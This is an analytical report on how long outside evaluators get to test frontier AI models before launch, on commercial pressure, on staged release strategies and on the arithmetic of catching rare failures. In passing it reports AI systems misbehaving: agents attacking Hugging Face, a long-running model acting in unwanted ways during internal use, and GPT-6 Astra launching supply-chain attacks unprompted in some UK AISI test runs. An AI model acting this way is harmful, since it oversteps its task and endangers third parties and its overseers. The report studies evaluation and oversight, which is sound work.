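The timing of these events does not show that either company cut a test short for its listing. A listing can also give a company reason to be careful, since a serious incident would now cost its shareholders money. Anthropic named "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But investors react to ordinary business news much more often than to disasters. On 24 November, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI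 Reportedly Warn*. It is harder for an executive to argue for postponing a launch in such a week.

### Advice without a veto

These pressures would matter less if the people responsible for safety could refuse to approve a launch, but at OpenAI they only advise the executives, who make the decision. One sign of the problem is that the launch date determines how long the review takes, as it did for GPT-4o. Before that launch, the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI should have used the review to help decide when to launch.

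Sometimes a company does not wait for a review. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release, and Microsoft says they used this process for GPT-4. Yet in 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without their knowledge, before the board had approved it and months before the public launch. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* takes this account from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

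According to the same account, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but its leadership did not know it had gone ahead. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a similar account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In that account, Altman failed to tell the board about the unapproved test. He also told the board that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

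Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had. The use of GPT-4 in India is therefore well established, but the claim that the board had not approved it comes from insiders, and the New Yorker and Hagey may have spoken to some of the same people.

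Nobody in these accounts explains why Microsoft went ahead, so the test is not clear evidence of launch pressure. It shows that a review board offers little protection if a company can give users a model without the board's approval and face no consequences. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

Staff who do not know which tests the company has promised to run are also unlikely to notice that one is missing, let alone hold up a launch over it. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that they could never really tell what the company had promised to do, whether it had done it or who was responsible.

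### Doubts that count only if testers can prove them

When a company treats launching as the default, testers who have doubts must find proof that something is wrong, and a short testing window gives them little time to do so. The sign of this default at a launch meeting is that managers ask whether anyone has found a reason to stop, rather than whether the tests were good enough to reveal one. GPT-4o's fallback plan also required proof of a problem, since only an alarming result would have changed which version OpenAI launched.

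Another sign is that managers discount a concern because the tester cannot express it as a number. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". NBC Los Angeles reports that OpenAI later wrote that this was the wrong call. The testers had noticed the problem in time, so a longer testing window might not have helped unless the company had also been willing to act on their judgement.

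In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is the best evidence against the idea that companies always give in to commercial pressure, because OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing at the time. However, it was also dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a month earlier, which may have made it more cautious than usual.

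### The weight of the staff accounts

In the most recent account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. More than two dozen sources described internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely, and some thought they should stop training new ones. Researchers and other staff said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

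OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A company that keeps a model for its own use can avoid the tests that come with a public release while still running many of the risks.

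The employees in this report were worried about a future decision. They did not describe tests that a company had cut short, and both companies were still holding the models back. The report is therefore good evidence that employees were worried, but weaker evidence of what executives will do. IBTimes UK noted that the report named none of the employees and included no response from executives to the specific claim about profits.

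Most of the evidence about launch pressure comes from anonymous sources, so it is hard to check how much each person knew. Staff can have reasons to stay anonymous even if everything they say is true. The Washington Post's sources feared retaliation, and in June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public. But journalists are also more likely to hear from unhappy employees than from those who thought the testing was fine.

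Some former OpenAI employees have spoken under their own names. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, complained that AI companies were "all in a rush" and that no law made them tell the public what their models could do.

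Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. Neither statement was about testing time, so nearly all the named witnesses to shortened tests come from OpenAI.

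Most coverage of o3's testing repeats a single Financial Times report, and most coverage of GPT-4o's repeats the Washington Post's reporting, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles suggests. But the two investigations were separate, nine months apart, and both found that OpenAI had left testers very little time before a launch. OpenAI's side confirmed the most important facts about GPT-4o, including the single week of tests.

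The evidence on other developers is too thin to compare them with OpenAI. OpenAI may have cut testing more than its rivals, or it may have had more journalists asking about it and more former employees willing to talk. A lack of complaints about a company may mean that it gave its testers plenty of time, or that it had no outside testers and few staff who expected them.

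## Counting the testing window a developer gave

Staff accounts of rushed testing are hard to check, but some of the relevant dates are public. Developers publish a few in system cards and evaluators publish others in their reports, so anyone can use them to count the days allowed for testing.

miclchen has done much of this work for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The compiler spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original documents. The durations for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 match what OpenAI and METR published.

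Even so, the compilation counts days in two different ways. It says METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for 6 days, from 3 to 9 September 2024, which leaves out one of the end dates. It says SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for 8 days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which includes both. Counted the second way, METR had 7 days. The difference is small, but one day matters when the whole window is a week. In another small slip, the compilation credits a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al.", but the same sentence appears in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

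### The dates to look for

A complete record would give the dates when the evaluator first had the model, when it handed over preliminary findings, when the company decided to release, and when the model was released. It would also identify each checkpoint the evaluator received and show whether customers got the same one.

The testing window ends with the release decision, but no entry in the compilation includes that date, so an outsider has to count to the release date, which gives an upper limit. Counting to the date of the preliminary findings gives a more cautious figure, because the developer has less time to act on anything the evaluator learns later.

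It helps to count weekdays as well as calendar days, because a week of access usually includes five working days. Software can run tests over a weekend, but most of the people who read the results are off work then. The 20 days in the EU's code of practice are business days.

When a document gives no dates, other details can narrow down the testing window. An evaluator that publishes its report on launch day must have had the model earlier, though this doesn't show how much earlier. Version labels can also help, because testing of a version can't have started before the developer produced it.

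### METR and GPT-5

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, according to miclchen. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The intervals are as follows, leaving out the release day itself:

| Interval | Calendar days | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| First access to preliminary results | 22 | 17 |
| Preliminary results to release | 6 | 3 |
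| First access to release | 28 | 20 |

Other sources support most of this. In a forum comment about what METR had redacted from its report, Lucas Sato mentions an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that METR's work "spanned 3 weeks", which fits the 22 days between first access and preliminary results. Only the compilation gives the exact starting date of 10 July.

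"Three weeks" is a fair description of how long METR had GPT-5, but "four weeks" is doubtful. It is unclear whether METR kept its access after 1 August, or when OpenAI decided to release. The system card mentions a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group but does not date it. If OpenAI decided on 6 August, the window was 20 working days, which matches the figure in the EU code. If it decided by 1 August, METR had at most 17 working days, and its preliminary results may have arrived too late to influence the decision.

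The same card shows that evaluators can get very different testing windows for the same model. SecureBio's results are labeled "July 13" for the ordinary version of GPT-5 and "July 26" for a helpful-only version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. If these labels are the dates of the versions, SecureBio had the helpful-only version for at most 12 days before release, eight of them weekdays, and METR's first checkpoint would be older than both of SecureBio's. The helpful-only version mattered most for SecureBio's longer tests, because the ordinary version refused every prompt in them.

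The number of days of access is also a poor measure of how much work testers did. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards, roughly equivalent to two people working full time. In another exercise, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which gave specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a bioweapon. In total, OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, an average of about 12 hours each.

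Some risks arise before a model's public release, so the release date is the wrong endpoint for judging whether testing for them came early enough. METR was looking for risks that arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it. It pointed out that if it had found a significant risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it received GPT-5. Even a very long testing window before public release would not fix this.

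### When the checkpoint changes

METR's record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is much more detailed, and it shows how little a phrase like "two weeks" can reveal. In its report on the model, METR lists what happened on each day:

- On 4 November 2025 it received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received another.
- On 11 November it learned that this second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its evaluations again.
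- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected nearly all the results in its published report after the warning on 12 November. By then it had been working for eight days and had two days left before the preliminary report was due. The final report came out on 19 November, so METR collected the main results in a week at most.

The first eight days were still useful. METR looked for faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an early checkpoint, and it used an early checkpoint for three of its five attempts at each of two very long programming tasks. It also asked OpenAI how it had trained the model, and had answers to the most important questions by 10 November. Most of this work did not require the exact version that customers would get, although the time horizon measurement did.

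The same problem affects GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the two checkpoints SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio plans to repeat its evaluations on the deployed one. SecureBio therefore spent no days before launch testing the exact version that OpenAI released. METR also spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, according to a copy of METR's post on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

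Small differences between checkpoints may not matter, but an outsider cannot tell how small they are, and the evaluator may not know either. A useful count therefore gives the total time the evaluator had access to any checkpoint and, separately, the time it had access to the final one.

### The published record

The table lists the main published testing windows. The third column gives the time as the developer or evaluator described it, and the fourth gives the calendar days from first access to release. A dash means the compilation quotes no date of first access. "Not disclosed" means the source describes the testing but does not give the information. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models.

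| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated testing time | First access to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testers | "A number of weeks" | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June | About 10 weeks | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 9 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About a week | miclchen, Longterm Wiki |
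| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | – | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 28 days | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days | Charnock and colleagues, miclchen |
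| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 15 days, to METR's report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | No total given | 12 days | miclchen |
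| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 21 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 (capability tests) | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular, Apollo Research | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | METR |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | From 3 June | 23 days to preview, 36 to general release | OpenAI's July system card |

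OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". Both figures may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR probably included time for something else, such as preparation or writing up.

UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. That is seven calendar days, or five working days, and UK AISI had to deliver its findings in time for the system card, so the description "less than a week" is consistent with the dates. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

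Two testing windows of equal length can differ a great deal in how useful they are to the developer, depending on when they end. UK AISI began its eight days of testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November, and Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. If the eight days include the first, testing ended on 20 November and left Anthropic one working day before the launch. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for about as long but finished two weeks before OpenAI published the system card, which gave OpenAI much more time to respond to the findings.

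A tester can have access to a model for longer than it spends testing it. Apollo got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, 12 days before the model launched on a Thursday. Only eight weekdays fell between those dates, and Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than the 12 days, according to the compilation.

GPT-5.6 had two release dates, so its testing window can be counted in two ways. Four private red-teaming organisations had access 23 days (17 weekdays) before the limited preview and 36 days (26 weekdays) before general release. The shorter figure is the right one for judging whether OpenAI was ready to give any customers access. The longer figure applies to the decision on general release, and quoting it alone would be misleading.

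Claude Mythos Preview has no general release date. R&D World reported that Anthropic decided against a general release because the model can find and exploit software flaws. Its testing window therefore has to be counted up to the date Anthropic first gave it to selected users.

Outsiders have less information in METR's reports for counting the testing windows of newer models. Its account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied, including the final checkpoint, but gives no dates of access. METR's list of evaluation reports includes one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026 and produced in partnership with the company. The list has no entry for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone counting the testing windows for these models has to start from the developers' system cards or from other evaluators.

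METR has tested some models that have no entry in the list. It measured Mythos Preview's time horizon without adding an entry. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) names Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4 among the models it evaluated in mid-2025, and the list includes none of these four. METR also tests some models after release without the developer's involvement, so an evaluation alone does not prove that METR had early access.

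### Reconciling the dates with press reports

The Washington Post's account of a single week of testing for GPT-4o does not contradict the longer window in OpenAI's system card, because the two figures describe different people doing different work on different versions of the model. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, red-teamers had access from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May.

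The single week was for the preparedness team's evaluations for catastrophic risks. The red-teamers were outside people who tested a series of snapshots "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity", some of which were probably quite unlike the model that OpenAI launched. Their work ran for ten weeks before the launch and about six weeks after it, but OpenAI does not say how long any individual tester had.

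The one-week figure matters more for judging the release decision. The preparedness team's tests were meant to establish whether the model was too dangerous to launch, and months of work on earlier snapshots could not replace them. But the Post's report does not mean that people had tested GPT-4o for only a week.

METR's list includes a report on GPT-4o dated 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. OpenAI did not have the finished report when it decided to release the model, though METR may have done some of its testing before the launch. The fact that OpenAI worked with METR on the evaluation therefore does not show that the findings informed the release.

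The conflicting accounts of o3's testing window are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times' sources spoke of days, but METR had three weeks with the model. METR, one of several groups that might test a model, may have had more time than the others. Or the sources may have meant only the time they had with the final checkpoint. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing who the sources were.

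The newspaper's broader claim about OpenAI's recent models fits the documents well. METR had about a week each with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, the two OpenAI models listed before o3. By METR's dates, it had three weeks with o3, which was an improvement, although its use of the word "only" suggests that it still found this too short.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates how far testing time fell. Six months was the longest that any tester had with GPT-4, while "days" seems to describe the testers with the least time. A fair comparison would use the longest windows for both models, the shortest windows for both, or the time the same evaluator had with each.

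### Whether windows are getting shorter

METR's work with OpenAI is the longest series in the table for a single evaluator and developer. METR's testing time rose from about a week in September 2024 and February 2025 to about three weeks in April and August 2025, then fell to two weeks in November. The November figure is for a modest update to GPT-5, which METR had good reason to test less. The series ends there because METR published no dates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

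The evidence that testing windows shrank is a little stronger for Anthropic, but it rests on very few models. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5, and three working days with Opus 4.6. The eight days began on a Thursday and included six weekdays, so UK AISI's working time halved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. However, CAISI had one week with each of those two models. The shorter window may therefore reflect UK AISI's own schedule or choice of tests, rather than a decision by Anthropic to shorten testing for everyone.

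*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* complains that outside testers now get only days and that Anthropic releases new models every month or two. The documented testing windows for Opus 4.6 support the first claim. As for the second, Opus 4.6 was released 73 days after Opus 4.5. A testing window of 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, would have fitted into that gap but taken up 38% of it.

Among the evaluators in the table that measured dangerous abilities, only METR, testing GPT-5, had the 20 working days set out in the EU code, and only if the count runs up to the launch. Models with no published dates could have had longer or shorter windows.

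Those gaps make it risky to calculate an average or draw a trend across different evaluators. The compilation includes only models with a published testing duration, and it states that many others had outside evaluations of unpublished length. The omissions could bias the table in either direction, because developers have a reason to advertise long testing windows and evaluators have a reason to report very short ones as a limitation. The information can be patchy even within one document. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, describes capability tests by five outside evaluators but gives dates only for SecureBio's.

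Contracts may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with evaluators. Under these agreements, evaluators must get written approval before publishing, and the terms themselves are confidential. An evaluator might therefore need OpenAI's permission to reveal how much access it had negotiated.

OpenAI sometimes gives that permission. It approved METR's day-by-day record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including the awkward detail about the bug, and METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions. The lack of dates for GPT-5.6 Sol is not evidence that OpenAI withheld approval, because METR may have chosen to write a shorter report.

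Nearly all the entries concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has one entry, for a model from February 2024, and Meta and xAI have none. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but Google's entry gives no exact duration, so readers cannot tell from the table whether Anthropic gave testers less time than Google did, and a company that publishes no dates avoids the comparison.

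## Choosing the stages of a release

A developer that releases a model after a week or two of outside testing still has much to learn about it. It can keep learning while limiting the harm a failure would do by giving some customers access before others. This works only if early users are likely to encounter the failures that matter and the developer has time to notice and respond to them before expanding access.

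*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from closed to open. At the first, only the developer's own staff can use the model. The second is staged release, the third is hosted access through a website or app, and the fourth is access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. At the fifth, people can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on their own computers. At the sixth, the developer also publishes everything else, including the training data.

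More open releases let outsiders study the model more thoroughly, but the developer can do less about misuse. Staged release fits awkwardly among Solaiman's six levels of access because it is a way of moving between them. Solaiman treats gating, or deciding who gets access, as a separate choice. For example, a company can restrict a downloadable model to approved researchers or open a hosted one to everybody.

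### What each stage can reveal

The table lists the stages a developer can choose from, roughly in order of how many people get the model.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Failures in long, real tasks | Misuse by strangers, and uses that staff have no reason to try | Yes, apart from damage already done |
| External evaluators | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Failures that appear only in ordinary work or after very heavy use | Yes |
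| Limited preview for vetted partners | Problems in real products | Attacks by people who would not pass the vetting | Mostly, if the developer hosts the model |
| Small share of ordinary users | Fairly rare accidents and some early misuse | The rarest failures | Mostly |
| General release | Very rare failures and determined misuse | Harm that happens outside the developer's view | Partly, since customers come to depend on the model |
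| Open weights | What people can do with full control of the model | Most actual use, which the developer cannot monitor | No |

Vetted partners are probably the customers least likely to attack a model, so a preview among them is a good way to find accidents but not misuse. Evaluators who deliberately attack the safeguards, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.6, can find some of the potential misuse that a preview misses, so a preview does not replace their work.

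A developer that moves from general release to open weights loses nearly all control over the model. If it hosts the model on its own servers, it can watch for suspicious activity, limit how many requests people send, or shut the model off. Once people have the weights, it can do none of this, and they can remove safety controls such as content filters.

### Users, functions and sizes

The simplest way to divide a release is by number of users. OpenAI first released GPT-3 and InstructGPT in private beta, with a waiting list, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. A random share of customers is better than a waiting list for finding accidents, because people who sign up early may use a model quite differently from those who come later.

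Dividing a release by kind of user suits dangers that depend on who has the model. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can give it first to organisations that maintain important software, so they can repair the flaws before attackers find them. But the developer needs a reliable way to tell users apart. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Quartz reported that Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because it had no workable way to sort users by nationality.

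A developer can also give everyone the model but switch on only some of its functions. With GPT-3, OpenAI capped the length of generated text because it was worried about long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot that allowed longer text and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. The pilot was a good use of a small stage because it tested whether the restriction worked.

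Finally, a developer can release a small version of a model before the larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This helps only if the small version is clearly less dangerous and its problems predict those of the larger ones. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, including Luna, the cheapest, so releasing Luna first would not have avoided the risks that the rating covers.

### The arithmetic of exposure

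Suppose a preview produces 10,000 sessions a day, where a session is one conversation or task, and lasts 14 days. That makes 140,000 sessions. By the same reasoning as for test runs, the chance of seeing a failure of probability *p* at least once in *N* independent sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which for small *p* is about 1 − e^(−*pN*).

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, *pN* is 14, and the chance of missing it in the preview is less than one in a million. For one that occurs once in 10 million sessions, *pN* is only 0.014, and the chance of seeing it is about 1.4%. If general release brings 100 million sessions a day, the common failure will occur about 10,000 times a day and the rare one about 10 times. A well-run preview can therefore miss a failure that occurs about 10 times on launch day.

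The next table gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once in 14 days at different stages. The session numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Sessions a day | Fails once in 10,000 | Fails once in 1 million | Fails once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1,000 | 75% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Limited preview | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 1% of customers | 1 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 75% |
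| General release | 100 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These numbers strongly support opening a model to a small share of customers between the preview and general release. With 1% of customers, the developer has a 75% chance of seeing the one-in-10-million failure within two weeks, and an average of 1.4 such failures would occur in that time. After 30 days the chance is 95%, which the preview would take more than eight years to reach.

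Here too, somebody has to notice the failures. If monitoring and user complaints together catch a share *d* of them, and *S* is the number of sessions a day, the number of days needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is roughly

*T* = 3/(*pdS*).

If a failure occurs once in a million sessions and monitoring catches half of all cases, *T* is 600 days in the preview and six days with 1% of customers. Better monitoring shortens a stage just as adding users does, but it doesn't expose more people to the model.

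A lack of variety among the partners is harder to make up for. If a model fails only when it handles hospital records, and no preview partner is a hospital, extending the preview will not reveal the failure.

Developers can use a small sample of test queries to forecast the risk of bad behaviour across many more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, such as helping a user make dangerous chemicals. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities changes predictably as the number of queries grows, so they can extrapolate it to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

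If that result carried over to the preview above, its 140,000 sessions would support a forecast for 140 million sessions, or about a day and a half of general release. This would be much better than waiting for the failure to happen. But the developer has to choose which behaviour to forecast, so the method does not help with failures that nobody has thought of.

Some failures are too serious to find by letting them happen. If a single case could be catastrophic, an average of 1.4 cases in two weeks is too many, and the developer needs to put safeguards in place or switch off the dangerous function before the stage begins.

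### Four staged releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019 and released four versions for anyone to download over nine months, from smallest to largest. The first had 124 million parameters (roughly the same as weights), followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts on social media.

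Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research partners access to the model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people hand-picked fake news stories that the model had written. People found stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. OpenAI needed this kind of evidence for its last decision, since it suggested that the largest version would add little to this particular danger.

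Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's simple detector of machine-written text was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on smaller versions also did worse on text from larger ones. When a model is released in stages from smallest to largest, a safeguard that works at one stage may therefore fail at the next.

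OpenAI also monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, though it acknowledged that governments and other skilled groups would be harder to spot. By the end, keeping the model secret was becoming less useful because other people had built similar models and one group had published theirs. GPT-2 is still a good example of how to report a staged release, because OpenAI explained its reasons, named its partners and published their findings, including unfavourable ones.

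In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users because of the model's hacking abilities, with no second stage planned. Anthropic could still use what it learned from these users to shape its access rules and its next models, but it didn't have to determine whether this model was ready for everyone. METR's time-horizon estimate came from its own tests and doesn't show whether the restricted access worked.

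Two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 while the administration was still working out how to test such models. It was the first such request the US government had made before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

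OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June 2026. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that it had 20 partners and quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, the company announced a general release on 9 July.

The two sides disagree about who made that decision. Axios's *Scoop* cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI approval. A White House official denied this and said the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". If the official is right, OpenAI alone judged that the preview had achieved its purpose. Axios links the wider release to CAISI's tests and to meetings with officials, not to anything the 20 partners found. The partners may have reported problems privately,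 but the main benefit of the preview seems to have been extra time for official testing.

OpenAI staged the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by limiting both who could use the model and which functions they could use. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for computer attacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later OpenAI began giving access to a limited set of organisations. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

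Releasing a model to groups of users a few days apart leaves little time to learn anything. The restriction on functions matters much more, because it stays in place after general release. On 28 September, The Next Web reported UK AISI's tests of a pre-release Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports keeping the safeguards on, but it came from evaluators, not early customers.

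### The argument over learning from use

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It releases systems, learns from the problems people run into, and improves its safeguards in response. This is broader than staged release, since a company could also do it by launching each model to everyone at once and fixing problems afterwards.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI progresses steadily, as the company now expects, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. If AI were instead going to leap suddenly from toy problems to world-changing power, developers could only practise for that moment, and they would have to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant.

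OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this. The company had prepared mainly for dangers such as political propaganda and malicious code. It stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, often for things it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It also found that standard academic tests often didn't match the misuse it saw.

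OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways while employees were using it. The company's tests had not caught this behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Developers can clearly learn things from a model's use that they would not have learned in a laboratory. But OpenAI limited access in both of its examples. GPT-3's API had a waiting list until shortly before OpenAI published its lessons, and only some employees could use the long-running model. These cases are good evidence for small, closely watched stages, but weaker evidence for moving quickly to general release.

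Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's account of its history in March 2025. He had helped write both the GPT-2 report and the lessons from GPT-3, so he was not opposed to learning from use. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Brundage replied that this belief had played no part, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing lessons at each one was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his larger worry that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company acted on their concerns.

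The 2019 report justifies the delay by citing specific kinds of misuse, which supports Brundage's account of the history. His worry about the burden of proof is more speculative, because he inferred it from how OpenAI described the past. In the same post, OpenAI also wrote that it might limit a risky model to trusted users. Still, OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o put the burden of proof where Brundage worried it would fall.

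Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. Experience with one model is less useful for predicting the next if the next can do something new and dangerous, which is also when the developer most needs to know what to expect. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

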